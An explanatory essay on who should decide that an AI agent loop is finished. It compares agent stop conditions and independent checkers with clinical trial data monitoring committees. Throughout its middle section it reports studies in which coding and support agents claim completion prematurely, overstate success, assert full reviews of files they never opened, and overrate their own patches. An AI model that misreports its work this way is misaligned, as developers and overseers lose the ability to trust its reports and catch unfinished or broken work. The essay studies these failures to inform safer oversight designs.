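# Who Should Decide That an AI Review Loop Is Finished? Lessons from the Monitoring of Clinical Trials

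## What does it mean to decide that an AI loop is finished?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a file editor or a command line, without a person typing each instruction. Agents work in loops. The model calls a tool, the software around it returns the result, and the cycle repeats until a stop condition ends it. *Loop Engineering* (Lulla, Nersesyan and colleagues, 2026) lists a final response, an achieved goal and a time limit as examples of stop conditions. In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, commands that keep the agent working, turn after turn, toward a goal the user has set. The longer a loop runs unattended, the more it matters who or what decides that the work is done.

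GitHub, the code-hosting company, runs a loop of this kind in its Copilot coding agent. A developer gives the agent a problem. The agent writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), an automatic reviewer comments on it, and the agent revises it. In one session that GitHub (2026) described, the agent found that its code for joining pieces of text was needlessly complicated and simplified it. The agent asks a person to review the change only after this back-and-forth. The work is therefore judged "done" twice, first when the patch goes to a person and again when a person agrees to merge it.

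Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* traces Claude Code through a request to fix the failing tests in one file. On the first turn, the model runs the tests and three fail. On the second, it reads the code. On the third, it edits the code and runs the tests again, and all three pass. It then writes one sentence reporting the fix, and the loop ends because this reply contains no tool call. The software does not compare the sentence with the test results. If the model had written the same sentence after the first turn, with three tests still failing, the loop would also have ended, unless the developer had added their own check.

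Four terms make such cases easier to compare. The **working agent** is the AI system that produces or revises the work inside a loop. A **checker** is whatever judges the work, whether another model, a program, a measurement or a person. A **look** is one check of the evidence at which the process may stop. **Stopping authority** is the power to end a process and make its current result final. In Anthropic's example, the test suite was a checker, but the working agent had all the stopping authority.

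Whoever holds that authority can make two kinds of mistake. A **premature stop** ends the loop while the work is still unfinished or wrong. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) records one in a simulated telecom task. The model called the function that ends the run when the data connection was running at 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200. VentureBeat describes a code migration that looked complete although several pieces had never compiled, which took days to discover. **Over-continuation** keeps the loop running after further rounds have stopped helping or have begun to do harm. The failures that Lulla and colleagues collected from practitioners include fix loops that never end.

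A stopping rule can easily avoid either error by committing the other. Liu (2026) points out in *When May an Agent Stop?* that a rule of always continuing would never accept unsupported work, but would be useless.

### Producing, judging and ending

Any AI review loop involves three powers: producing the evidence, judging it, and ending the process. People treat them as one because in the simplest loop the working agent has all three. It chooses which tests to run, reads the results, and decides when to stop.

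Codex comes close to that arrangement even in its goal mode, which OpenAI built for work lasting hours. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the text of the goal is also the completion criterion, and Codex itself uses it to decide whether the task is complete. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* says that Codex will stop "when it's confident it has reached the stopping condition". OpenAI advises users to define commands that prove progress, but the working agent still reads the commands' output and decides whether the goal has been met.

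Anthropic designed its command of the same name differently. After each turn, Claude Code sends the user's condition and the conversation so far to a second, smaller model. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, that model returns one of three verdicts: met, not yet met, or impossible. "Met" ends the loop, while "not yet met" starts another turn with the smaller model's reason as guidance. Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr told VentureBeat he found it interesting that two labs had shipped the same command days apart and disagreed about "who gets to declare 'done.'"

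The disagreement is real, but Anthropic's design moves only two of the three powers away from the working agent. The evaluator calls no tools, so it cannot run a test or open a file, and it sees only what the agent has already put into the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users to write conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate, such as a test command that exits without an error. A second judge that relies on the agent's evidence is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because it has nothing else to go on if the agent runs the wrong tests or reports a result carelessly.

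Judging the work can also be separate from ending the loop. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a code-review loop in which one model reviews the work and another criticises the review, while a fixed rule determines when to stop. The loop ends only if the reviewer finds no flaws on the first pass and the critic agrees at once. Otherwise, even if the two models later agree, the working agent edits the code and the review starts again on the new version. This rule strongly protects against stopping too early, but it risks continuing too long, since a reviewer that always finds some small fault will keep the loop going.

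### How loops end today

Loops now end in four main ways: the model signals that it is done, a counter or budget runs out, a separate checker approves the work, or a person signs off.

The model's own signal is the commonest default. Wang and colleagues surveyed seventeen widely used agent frameworks, the software kits from which developers build agents. Of each they asked how the loop decides after a turn whether to go on, and where the signal behind that decision comes from. In normal use, thirteen of the seventeen rely on a signal that the model generates. In three, the framework's own code decides from recorded state or a counter. The last, CrewAI, documents a maximum number of iterations but no rule for normal completion, so Wang and colleagues left it unclassified. The excerpts they recorded from each framework's documentation or code allow a finer sorting:

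| What ends the loop | Frameworks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The model replies without calling a tool | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK, LangGraph (prebuilt agent), LangChain, Vercel AI SDK, Agno | 6 |
| The model calls a special finishing tool | smolagents, Google ADK, AutoGPT (classic) | 3 |
| The model writes an agreed marker in its text | CAMEL, AutoGen | 2 |
| The model signals, in a form left undocumented | MetaGPT, Mastra | 2 |
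| Framework code decides from state or a counter | LlamaIndex Workflows, Semantic Kernel, Dify | 3 |
| Unclassified | CrewAI | 1 |

Wang and colleagues chose the seventeen for coverage, not at random, and defaults change, so the count describes this set and is weak evidence of how most agents behave. They found a similar pattern in the source code of five systems that ship inside deployed products, including the home-automation software Home Assistant. All five control the loop by checking whether the model has called a tool, and three also add a cap.

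A reply without a tool call does not reliably show that an agent has finished, because the agent may instead be asking a question or have lost track of the task. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, still treats such a reply as the end of the task. When the model sends text with no tool call, the software sets the run's status to "finished", which the code defines as having completed the current task. The code also has a "stuck" status, but a separate detector assigns it in other circumstances. An agent that breaks off halfway with a remark is therefore recorded as having completed its task. When Wang and colleagues ran agents under a rule that hands control back after any reply without a tool call, 45.5 percent of runs stalled because the agent sent text when it needed to act. This problem is separate from whether agents report their progress accurately, since the rule stops a run even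 when the agent has not claimed to be finished.

Counters and budgets stop a loop without assessing the work. They are needed because a loop with no effective bound on its feedback path can keep calling models and tools indefinitely (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *When Agents Do Not Stop*). Hou and colleagues analysed 6,549 agent repositories and, as Wang and colleagues note, did not count an exit that depends on the model as a bound. The limits that developers choose are a poor guide to when work is likely to be finished. Wang and colleagues found defaults of 5 rounds in Semantic Kernel, 10 in Home Assistant, 20 in Vercel's kit and 500 in OpenHands. The kits count slightly different things, but not different enough to explain a hundredfold range. In Anthropic's example of the failing tests, a limit of two turns would have stopped the agent just before it made the repair.

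A limit on turns can depend on a model's judgment or on a count kept by software. A user of Claude Code's goal command can add a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns". The working agent then reports its progress against the clause, and the evaluator judges from the conversation whether the limit has been reached. For the turn limit in Anthropic's developer kit, the software counts the turns, so that limit, unlike the clause, holds even when both models miscount.

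The survey has no category for a separate checker, perhaps because developers usually add one on top of a framework. Claude Code's goal command adds one, and OpenHands has a similar command in which a second model, ideally independent of the first, grades completion. If the work hasn't passed after ten rounds of grading, the default limit, OpenHands stops and returns the status "capped". A checker need not be a model. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) classified by hand the fifty loops in the Loop Library, a public catalogue of loop designs. Half rely mainly on a deterministic check, such as a program's exit code, and another fifth on a fixed rule about the text. Eleven rely mainly on a model as judge, and one on a person.

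These figures don't contradict the survey by Wang and colleagues, in which the model's signal ends the loop in thirteen of seventeen frameworks, because Macedo recorded what judges the work and the survey recorded what ends the process. An agent can run an objective test suite and still decide for itself whether the results are good enough to stop. Macedo's corpus also consists of published designs, so it shows what their writers intended and not how the loops behave in use.

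Sign-off by a person is the oldest arrangement, and GitHub has added a condition to it. Where a project requires approvals before a change goes in, approval from the person who asked Copilot for the change does not count toward the required number, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. GitHub in effect treats the requester as a party to the work. Human sign-off is weak when there are too many changes to review. Lulla and colleagues cite developers who observe that nightly loops can propose more changes than a team can read, at which point the reviewer becomes a "rubber stamp". The reviewer then still has formal authority to stop the loop but no longer judges the work.

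### Four reasons to stop

So far, "finished" has mostly meant that the work is good. A loop can also be ended for other reasons, and the party best placed to stop it for one reason may be badly placed to stop it for another.

A loop may stop for **success**, when the work meets its goal, or for **futility**, when success has become too unlikely to justify going on. It may also stop because of **harm**, when continuing would damage something, such as code that already worked or a live system that the agent can reach. Finally, it may stop because of an **exhausted budget** of time, money or turns.

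Writers on loop design insist on distinguishing success from the other ways a loop can end. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five exits that a production loop should have: the checker confirms the goal, the loop reaches its iteration cap, the budget runs out, recent rounds have produced no change, or a fatal error occurs. Only the confirmed goal counts as success. Macedo calls the end states success, no-op (there was nothing to do), blocked, stalled and exhausted, and 74 percent of the loops in the Loop Library name their end states. Anthropic's developer kit attaches the final text only to a run that ends in "success", so a program that checks the label can tell a finished run from one that hit its spending limit.

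A counter is enough to stop a loop when the budget runs out, because there is nothing to interpret and argument cannot change the count. But it has only half of stopping authority, because it can end the process without giving any reason to treat the current result as final.

When a loop ends in success, by contrast, stopping the process is trivial and the decision depends on the claim that the result is good enough. The working agent's job is to make that claim true, which is the main argument for having somebody else check it. In Liu's system, the agent may propose to stop, and a fixed program authorises or refuses the stop.

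It is harder to decide who should judge futility. Software can detect some cases mechanically, such as when the last three outputs are identical or each round's edits shrink toward nothing. Claude Code's evaluator can also declare a goal impossible, and Claude Code then records a failure. But a lack of progress does not prove that progress is impossible. According to Liu, a failed check neither permits the agent to claim completion nor proves that recovery is impossible, so a verdict of "stuck" needs its own rule. The working agent has seen every attempt, so its view is worth considering, but there is reason not to rely on it alone, because a report of being blocked ends the work even if a way forward remains.

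Neither Macedo's list nor the *Hitchhiker's Guide* list includes harm, which is a gap. Halting a loop by mistake usually just causes a delay, but letting it continue may do irreversible damage. There is therefore a good case for letting many parties, including the working agent, halt a loop because of harm, without letting any of them declare the result final by doing so.

Medicine has institutions for this problem. A clinical trial tests a treatment on people, and its **sponsor** is the company or body that initiates the trial and is responsible for it. The sponsor both runs the trial and wants a result, much like an AI agent that reports on whether its own task is complete. A **data monitoring committee** is an independent group that sees the trial's accumulating results and recommends continuing, changing or stopping it. As the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *FDA Releases Guidance on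 Data Monitoring Committees for Clinical Trial Management* (2024), the sponsor sets up the committee, which advises the sponsor but remains independent of it. The power to judge the evidence is therefore separate from the power to end the trial.

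## How well do AI agents know when their own work is done?

An independent judge takes time and money, and a loop would hardly need one if working agents could reliably tell when they had finished. Wang and colleagues found in a survey that most agent frameworks rely on the model's own signal that it has finished. They also tested how accurate such signals are, asking for reports throughout each task and not only at its end.

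### Reporting the stage of a task

They started with tau2-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer, for example by getting a phone's picture messages to work again. They added an instruction that the agent end every message to the customer with a tag naming the stage of the task. NEEDS_INFO meant that the agent was still gathering information, READY that it was about to act but had changed nothing yet, POST_OBS that it had changed something but work remained, and COMPLETED that no work remained.

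To find the correct tag for a message, Wang and colleagues replayed the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the simulated environment and read the resulting state. They did this before looking at the model's tag, so the correct tag did not depend on the agent's account of its own progress. The state cannot show whether an agent still needs information or is ready to act, so they accepted either of those tags until the state first changed.

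Eleven models ran the full set of telecom tasks. Four hardly ever wrote the tag. The other seven wrote it at 93 percent or more of the checkpoints, but whether it was correct depended heavily on the stage, as the results for four successive OpenAI models show:

| Model | Correct before acting | Correct in mid-task | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
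| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol wrapped about a third of its replies in JSON, a data format, and GPT-6 Astra wrapped all of them. Wang and colleagues removed the wrapper before calculating the scores above, so those scores better measure whether the model recognised the stage. Under the strict rules, GPT-6 Astra scored zero throughout, and a loop whose software expected a bare tag would have found none in its replies.

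Most mid-task errors understated the agent's progress. Among the five models that did worst in mid-task, 82 to 90 percent of the wrong tags were for a stage that the agent had already left, while in 10 to 18 percent the agent claimed completion too soon. Typically, an agent that had already changed the customer's settings still reported that it was about to begin. A loop that relied on such tags would be more likely to run too long than to stop too early.

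The newest models had a different weakness, in that they often failed to report that they had finished. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 tagged the stage of their work correctly at 74 to 100 percent of mid-task checkpoints but at only 48 to 64 percent of checkpoints after completion, where every wrong tag named an earlier stage.

Part of this reluctance may be a disagreement about what "completed" means. GPT-6 Astra never reported completion at the 18 checkpoints that followed a hand-off to a human agent, or at the 42 others where the customer had not yet written something like "works" or "thanks". Those 60 checkpoints account for most of its 70 errors after completion. A human support worker might also keep a case open until the customer confirmed the fix. Wang and colleagues identified confirmations by keyword search, so the pattern is suggestive but does not establish why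 the model did not report completion.

Telecom is also an unusually favourable setting for honest reports. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) counted how often agents on the same benchmark claimed success after failing. They did so in 3 percent of failures in telecom, where the customer can also act on the system, but in 45 to 48 percent in the domains where only the agent can. So although the tag experiment shows that errors occur in both directions, its low share of premature claims should not be generalised to other work.

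### What happened when the researchers tried to fix the reports

In natural conversations, the position of checkpoints depends on how the dialogue unfolds. Wang and colleagues therefore built StageIF, a testbed of twelve scripted tasks. They wrote each task's history in advance, including the assistant's earlier turns, and the model supplied only the next reply. In one task, a user wants a meeting moved and the participants notified. After the move succeeds, the model should report that work remains. It can fail by omitting the report, calling the notification tool instead, formatting the report incorrectly, or naming the wrong stage.

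Six of the seven models in the main test reported significantly better at completion than before it, by 29 to 89 percentage points. But the errors differed from those in tau2-bench. Most were missing reports or tool calls made in place of reports, and models named the wrong stage in no more than 14 percent of replies at any checkpoint. An agent that skips the report and goes on to notify the participants has broken the reporting rule, but it clearly hasn't concluded that the job is finished. StageIF is therefore better evidence of whether models deliver reports than of whether they know which stage they are in.

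The attempted fixes support the same conclusion. Telling the model the true stage closed at most a sixth of the gap, so ignorance of the stage is probably not the main cause. A reminder placed just before the reply improved the score by at most 9.3 points. It reduced missing reports but left the tool calls largely unchanged. Extended reasoning changed accuracy before completion by between −12.5 and +7.5 points on the four models where the researchers could confirm it had switched on, against gaps of 52 to 88 points.

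When a model had merely left out a report, asking for it with a separate, direct question worked well. The models chose the right stage in 98 percent of 2,654 such requests, although the correct answer was always "needs information". When a model had already claimed completion too soon, all 820 answers to the same question repeated the error. Deleting the earlier false tag from the conversation barely helped, so asking "are you sure?" is a poor safeguard against a premature stop.

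Agents' reports could also change even though the task stayed the same. When Wang and colleagues removed the tool needed for the unfinished step and added a note that another system would handle it, false reports of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 percent. Some models may have used "completed" to mean "nothing is left for me to do", which is reasonable to tell a colleague but dangerous to report to software that then ends the whole process.

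### How the stopping rule changed the outcome

Wang and colleagues then let eight models carry out the scripted tasks live under different stopping rules. The agents completed 40.8 percent of tasks when the software read the model's stage tag and ended the session if the tag was missing, and 53.8 percent when it handed control back after any reply without a tool call. Under the tag rule, missing tags ended 22.7 percent of sessions, while false claims of completion ended only 1.6 percent. The comparison is imperfect because only the agents under the tag rule had reporting instructions to follow.

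In another arrangement, the software checked the state of the task and told the agent to continue if steps remained. The completion rate was 81.1 percent when that message also allowed the agent to fill gaps with default values, and 40.8 percent when it did not. Agents under the other rules already had that permission, so 81.1 percent is the fairer figure to compare with theirs. Still, no longer letting the agent decide when to stop achieved little until the software also told it that it could use default values.

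### Finished is not the same as correct

A stage tag records whether steps remain, but an agent also has to judge whether the steps it took worked. The evidence on that judgment leans more clearly towards overconfidence. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult programming tasks, with a fresh copy of each model estimating the chance that the finished patch was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate was 73 percent, but it succeeded on only 35 percent of the tasks. The corresponding figures were 77 and 22 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61 and 27 percent for Claude Opus 4.5.

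Estimates made during the work were lower but hardly more useful. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate had fallen to 17 percent, below its true success rate. Confidence fell by similar amounts in runs that went on to succeed and in runs that failed, so a loop that stopped for futility whenever the agent's confidence dropped would also have ended runs that were going to succeed. Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence, but for GPT it lowered all the estimates by about the same amount and did not help to separate good patches from bad ones.

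Robot-control agents also report their successes more reliably than their failures. *CodeActionBench* (2026) compared agents' claims with an independent verifier's results in three sets of 75 attempts. The agents correctly claimed 88 to 98 percent of their successes but acknowledged only 29 to 70 percent of their failures. In some of the remaining failures, they made no claim.

Coding agents also misreport their work in ordinary use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports that coding agents had given to real developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of them. They also studied cases in which an agent backed down after a developer challenged a claim. Of the claims they could classify, 69 percent overstated success, though developers may be more likely to notice and contest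 that kind of error than any other.

### Earlier findings on self-correction and self-preference

Researchers had reason to distrust models' self-assessment before agents became common. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review and revise their answers without outside information. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5 to 89.0 percent. Earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5 percent. This gain depended on a stopping rule that users cannot apply in practice, because they don't already have the correct answers.

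The general claim in that title has not held up. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five newer models and found that unaided revision helped overall. The gains were largest on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, where Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 76 to 94 percent. On those puzzles, revision turned at most 2.1 percent of answers from right to wrong, compared with up to 13 percent on benchmarks of reasoning and expert knowledge. This supports Huang and colleagues' explanation that self-correction fails when a model cannot judge whether its answer is right.

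Models may also favour their own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 compare news summaries without telling them who had written each one. The models tended to prefer their own. The researchers then used training to change how well the models recognised their own writing, and the preference grew as recognition improved.

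Much of that effect now looks like ordinary judging error. A model that got a question wrong is likely to be unsure when comparing answers to that question, and may pick its own by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore measured how much more often a judge chose its own inferior answer than an equally inferior answer from another model. Uncertainty accounted for about 90 percent of the self-preference in four earlier experimental designs. When they repeated the summary experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed no excess preference for their own summaries.

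Some models do favour their own work on some tasks. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that judged a set of medical answers ranked its own more favourably than outside judges did, and hiding who had written each answer made little difference. The bias varies among coding agents. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than other models' patches, while Gemini rated GPT's patches above its own. Both were overconfident regardless, so self-preference cannot be the main reason that agents overrate their work.

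### Unable to judge, or rewarded for misjudging?

An agent may wrongly report success because it cannot tell that it has failed, or because its training rewarded reports of success whether or not they were true. A more capable model might recognize its failures, but it would still have an incentive to misreport them if it were trained the same way.

Models sometimes fail to flag errors that they can detect. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) gave models the same false statement either as part of their own reasoning or as something from outside, such as a user's message or a stored memory. On one set of arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B never explicitly rejected the error when it appeared only as the model's own thought, but did so 87 percent of the time when it also appeared as a memory. Models often worked out the right answer without flagging the mistake,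 so they could detect it, but this does not show that they gained anything by keeping quiet.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files and checked which files each agent had opened. Agents left at least one file unread in 68 percent of runs, and in 53 percent of those incomplete runs they explicitly claimed a full review. These claims involved no difficult judgment, because the agent's own record contradicted them. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may score a confident report above one that admits a gap. A more innocent explanation they consider possible is that doing the work and reporting it always coincided in training, so the model never learned the difference. They did not test either explanation. OpenAI has attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders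 that rewarded attempts that looked successful, but that is a developer's diagnosis of one system.

Behaviour alone rarely shows whether an agent believes its work is done. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) describes agents in simulated physical spaces that announced success after making no progress. They might have misread the situation or announced success as a default way to end the task, and the test could not distinguish between the two.

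The same limit applies to the tau2-bench and StageIF experiments. Wang and colleagues changed the instructions, tools and stopping rules, but not the rewards used to train the models. Their results can show that an agent fails to judge or report its progress correctly under given conditions, but not that it had an incentive to do so. Testing for an incentive would require training otherwise identical models under different rewards and comparing them on the same tasks. No such experiment is needed for the sponsor of a clinical trial, because its financial interest in the result is clear before the first patient enrols.

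## How do clinical trials divide the decision to stop?

In early randomised trials, which assigned patients to treatments by chance, the investigators, the funder, or a steering committee appointed by the funder usually monitored the results, rather than an independent committee. Ellenberg (2012), in *Protecting Clinical Trial Participants and Protecting Data Integrity*, recalls that there were no generally accepted numerical criteria for stopping, and that many people often knew the accumulating results. It was not unusual for a trial to stop as soon as the difference between treatments became statistically significant. If investigators keep checking, chance alone will often produce such a difference at some point, so stopping this way made false reports of benefit more likely.

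In 1967, outside advisers to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) proposed a formal committee to review a trial's data as they accumulated. According to *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, a 2024 draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), they reasoned that somebody had to watch the data to protect patients, but that nobody could expect people closely involved in designing and running a trial to be fully objective about the data. This argument doesn't assume dishonesty, and it applies whether insiders cannot see their errors or benefit from overlooking them.

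The first trials to use monitoring committees, earlier in the 1960s, were large government-funded studies of conditions such as heart attacks. Drug companies adopted the committees more widely in the 1990s. By then, statisticians had developed rules that let a trial stop early without raising its overall risk of a false positive. Since 2006, sponsors have also appointed data monitoring committees (DMCs) for many trials in rare diseases and in newborns, and some have one committee oversee a series of trials.

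The two main documents on current practice are drafts. The FDA published one in February 2024 to replace guidance from 2006, and Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* describes it as neither final nor in effect. Even a final version would consist mostly of recommendations. The other, *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. E20 covers trials whose protocol, or written plan, allows specified changes in response to interim results, including stopping early.

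E20 is probably still a draft. ICH released it for public comment in June 2025, and a year later the ICH assembly finalised only an annex on good clinical practice, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026). RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* describes an ICH announcement of 19 November 2026, but it was about a different guideline. Two industry complaints, one about E20 and one about the FDA's draft, do not concern who decides to stop. Drug companies complained that E20 would make them justify adaptive designs more fully than other designs, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, and a trade association for device makers told the FDA that its draft seemed to be mainly about drugs, according to RAPS.

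### One meeting of the committee

Suppose a company is testing a drug for heart failure against a placebo, an inactive imitation. The patients, their doctors and the company do not know who is receiving the drug. The committee meets to consider a planned **interim analysis** of the results, done before the trial is scheduled to end.

A statistician with no part in running the trial prepares the report by matching each outcome to the treatment the patient received, which "unblinds" the results. The FDA regards results as unblinded even when the report labels the treatment groups, or arms, only as A and B, because such labels can still reveal information.

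The meeting begins with an open session, which the sponsor, the investigators and FDA staff may attend. They discuss matters that do not reveal which treatment is doing better, such as how fast hospitals are recruiting, how many enrolled patients turned out to be ineligible, and whether the data are accurate and on time. The sponsor may also share information from outside the trial, such as the results of a trial of a similar drug.

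Everyone then leaves except the committee members and the statistician who prepared the report. In this closed session, the members compare deaths, hospital admissions and side effects between the arms. The FDA wants them to see benefits and harms together, since a side effect that is acceptable in a drug that saves lives may be unacceptable in one that does nothing. The members check the results against criteria set in advance, and usually demand less proof to stop for harm than for benefit. They can also ask for analyses outside the plan, such as an estimate of whether the trial still has a reasonable chance of succeeding.

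Most often the committee recommends that the trial continue as designed, and its report to the sponsor can consist of that recommendation alone. It may also recommend a change, a temporary halt to enrolment, or an end to the trial. If it recommends a change, the FDA advises it to give the sponsor only the minimum data needed for a reasonable decision. ICH allows more disclosure when the committee recommends stopping early. The sponsor may then see key efficacy and safety results, but these should go to designated staff outside the team running the trial. The committee keeps separate minutes of its open and closed sessions, and the FDA may ask for them after the trial.

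Other groups oversee parts of the same trial, and most of them do their work without seeing results by arm. The FDA draft divides the work roughly as follows:

| Group | Sees results by treatment arm? | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Independent statistician | Yes | Prepares and presents the closed report, without a vote |
| Data monitoring committee | Yes | Recommends continuing, changing or stopping |
| Sponsor | Not normally during the trial | Decides whether to accept the recommendation |
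| Steering committee | No | Follows recruitment and conduct, and may propose changes |
| Endpoint committee | No | Decides whether each reported event, such as a heart attack, meets the trial's definition |
| Institutional review board | Generally no | Judges whether the trial remains ethically acceptable |

Trials even give the classification of individual cases to a separate endpoint committee. The DMC has the expertise to decide whether a doubtful case counts as a heart attack, but the FDA says it should not, because its members know the totals. Someone who knows that the drug is narrowly ahead might unintentionally classify a borderline case differently.

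### The bias that each safeguard prevents

Every committee member should have agreed to a **charter** before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrols. It states who sees what, when they look, what they may recommend and the criteria for stopping early. Either the sponsor or the committee may draft it, but the other must agree. Without a charter, a committee that had already seen a promising result could choose a stopping threshold that the result already met.

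Committees rightly treat the criteria as guidelines rather than strict rules. A drug may meet the criterion for benefit just as an unexpected safety problem appears, and the trial may then need to continue until the balance of benefit and risk is clear. But Ellenberg argues that a committee should not ignore the criteria merely because it doubts that the effect is as large as it looks. Members that sceptical should have asked for stricter criteria at the start.

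Keeping early results confidential prevents them from changing how people behave during the trial. If the heart-failure drug showed only a small effect at the first look, investigators and patients might take this as proof that it does not work. Investigators might then recruit fewer people, and patients might stop taking the tablets or drop out, making the final result unreliable whether or not the drug worked. ICH describes such reactions as "difficult to predict and impossible to adjust for". It recommends keeping the totals by arm confidential even in trials where patients and doctors know each individual's treatment.

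A sponsor that hasn't seen the interim results is also free to improve the trial. Ellenberg imagines that during a heart failure trial, another study finds that a related drug prolongs life but does little for heart failure. The sponsor of the first trial might reasonably want to make survival its primary endpoint, the main outcome it will use to judge the drug. If the sponsor hasn't seen how survival compares between the arms of its own trial, nobody can accuse it of picking the outcome on which its drug is ahead.

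The FDA says that a monitoring committee's charter should bar the committee from any role in redesigning the trial once it has reviewed unblinded data. Otherwise, a difference that arose by chance could become the trial's main finding just because someone noticed it. The committee may still recommend changes for safety, such as a lower dose or the exclusion of patients at particular risk, and adaptations that the protocol specified in advance.

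Members may accept payment for serving on the committee, but they should have no other continuing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors. A member with such ties might be too lenient about harm or too severe about a rival's drug. The FDA also considers people with known strong views on the treatment usually unsuitable, because those views can bias them too.

Ellenberg gives the example of Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn from the market because of its effects on the heart and blood vessels. The chair of the DMC for one important Vioxx trial had substantial financial ties to the manufacturer. Many people suspected that these ties had made the chair examine the safety data less rigorously, perhaps without realising it. Nobody could prove or disprove this, which is a good reason to rule out such ties beforehand rather than wait for evidence of their influence.

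### Who makes the final decision

None of these safeguards gives the committee the power to end the trial. In the FDA draft, the DMC only advises, and the sponsor, the company that hopes to sell the drug, makes the final decision on whether to stop. But the sponsor gives up knowledge of the results for as long as the trial runs normally.

Clinical trials separate knowledge of the results from the power to act on them, rather than simply transferring power to outsiders. A sponsor might be tempted to stop when its drug looks best, but it can't tell when that is because it doesn't see the results. The monitoring committee sees them, but it cannot stop the trial and should have no stake in the result.

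The protection weakens once the committee recommends stopping. The sponsor may then see key results, weigh them against its own interests, and reject the advice. Several measures make it harder to do so quietly. When a recommendation concerns serious adverse events, US regulations require the sponsor to investigate whether it must be reported to the FDA. The FDA also asks sponsors to tell it about every safety-related recommendation, and asks committees to record their reasons in a form that regulators and ethics boards can read. These measures do more to expose bad decisions than to prevent them, and they do little about a sponsor that ends a trial for commercial reasons without a recommendation from the committee.

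The sponsor doesn't have full stopping authority either. It can end the trial, but regulators decide whether the evidence is good enough to approve the drug. A trial that stops early for benefit may have too little information about side effects, how long the benefit lasts, or important groups of patients. The FDA therefore suggests that sponsors may want to consult it about a recommendation to stop early for benefit.

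Few AI loops resemble this arrangement. A working agent normally sees every test result as it arrives, and in Claude Code's goal mode the second model's verdict alone can end the loop. Adding a second judge gives the loop a counterpart to the trial's committee, but it doesn't keep interim results from the agent. An agent repairing code needs to know which tests failed, whereas the FDA observes that people running a trial rarely need to know which arm is ahead.

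### Disputes about independence

The people best able to judge a trial often have connections to it. Ellenberg notes that the more experience scientists have in a field, the more likely they are to have some link to any given study. Committees generally exclude the manufacturer's employees and the study's own investigators, but practice varies for people who own a few of the company's shares or have worked on another trial of the same drug. The FDA warns that too rigid a definition of independence could rule out the most knowledgeable researchers. Its solution is to let insiders contribute what they know while limiting which sessions they attend and which data they see. This works well for facts about how the trial is running, but it helps less in the closed session, where members must interpret the results without the people who know the trial best.

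The same problem arises with the statistician. Traditionally, the study's main statistician also prepared the interim results for the committee. But if the sponsor then considers changing the primary endpoint, that statistician joins the discussion knowing which choice would favour the drug. Most industry trials now use two statisticians, one to work with the study team and another to report to the committee. Critics reply that the second statistician may know too little about the study to explain the data properly. They would keep the main statistician in both roles and bring in a new one only if a major change came up. This preserves expertise, but someone who has seen the results can influence whether the team considers a change at all.

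In 2012, Ellenberg thought the dispute was moving towards separation, and the recent drafts support that judgment. ICH calls for an independent statistical group that does no other work on the trial, preferably from outside the sponsor. The FDA's position is similar, but it adds that the statisticians must be very familiar with the trial and have enough time with the data. Separation seems the better default, since a sponsor can teach an outside statistician about the trial but has no way to undo an inside statistician's knowledge of the results.

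Confidentiality rules may not prevent leaks, because people can infer interim results from changes to a trial. Some protocols allow a trial to enrol more patients depending on the size of the effect at the interim analysis. Anyone who knows the formula and the new target can work out the effect. ICH suggests offering only a few possible targets, so that each fits a wide range of results, and keeping the formula in a confidential appendix to the charter. The sponsor can also tell hospitals only that recruitment is not yet complete. ICH concedes that even rigorous procedures may not fully protect a trial, and recommends checking for unexplained differences between the results before and after an interim analysis. This check may reveal a problem, but it cannot recover the result the trial would otherwise have produced.

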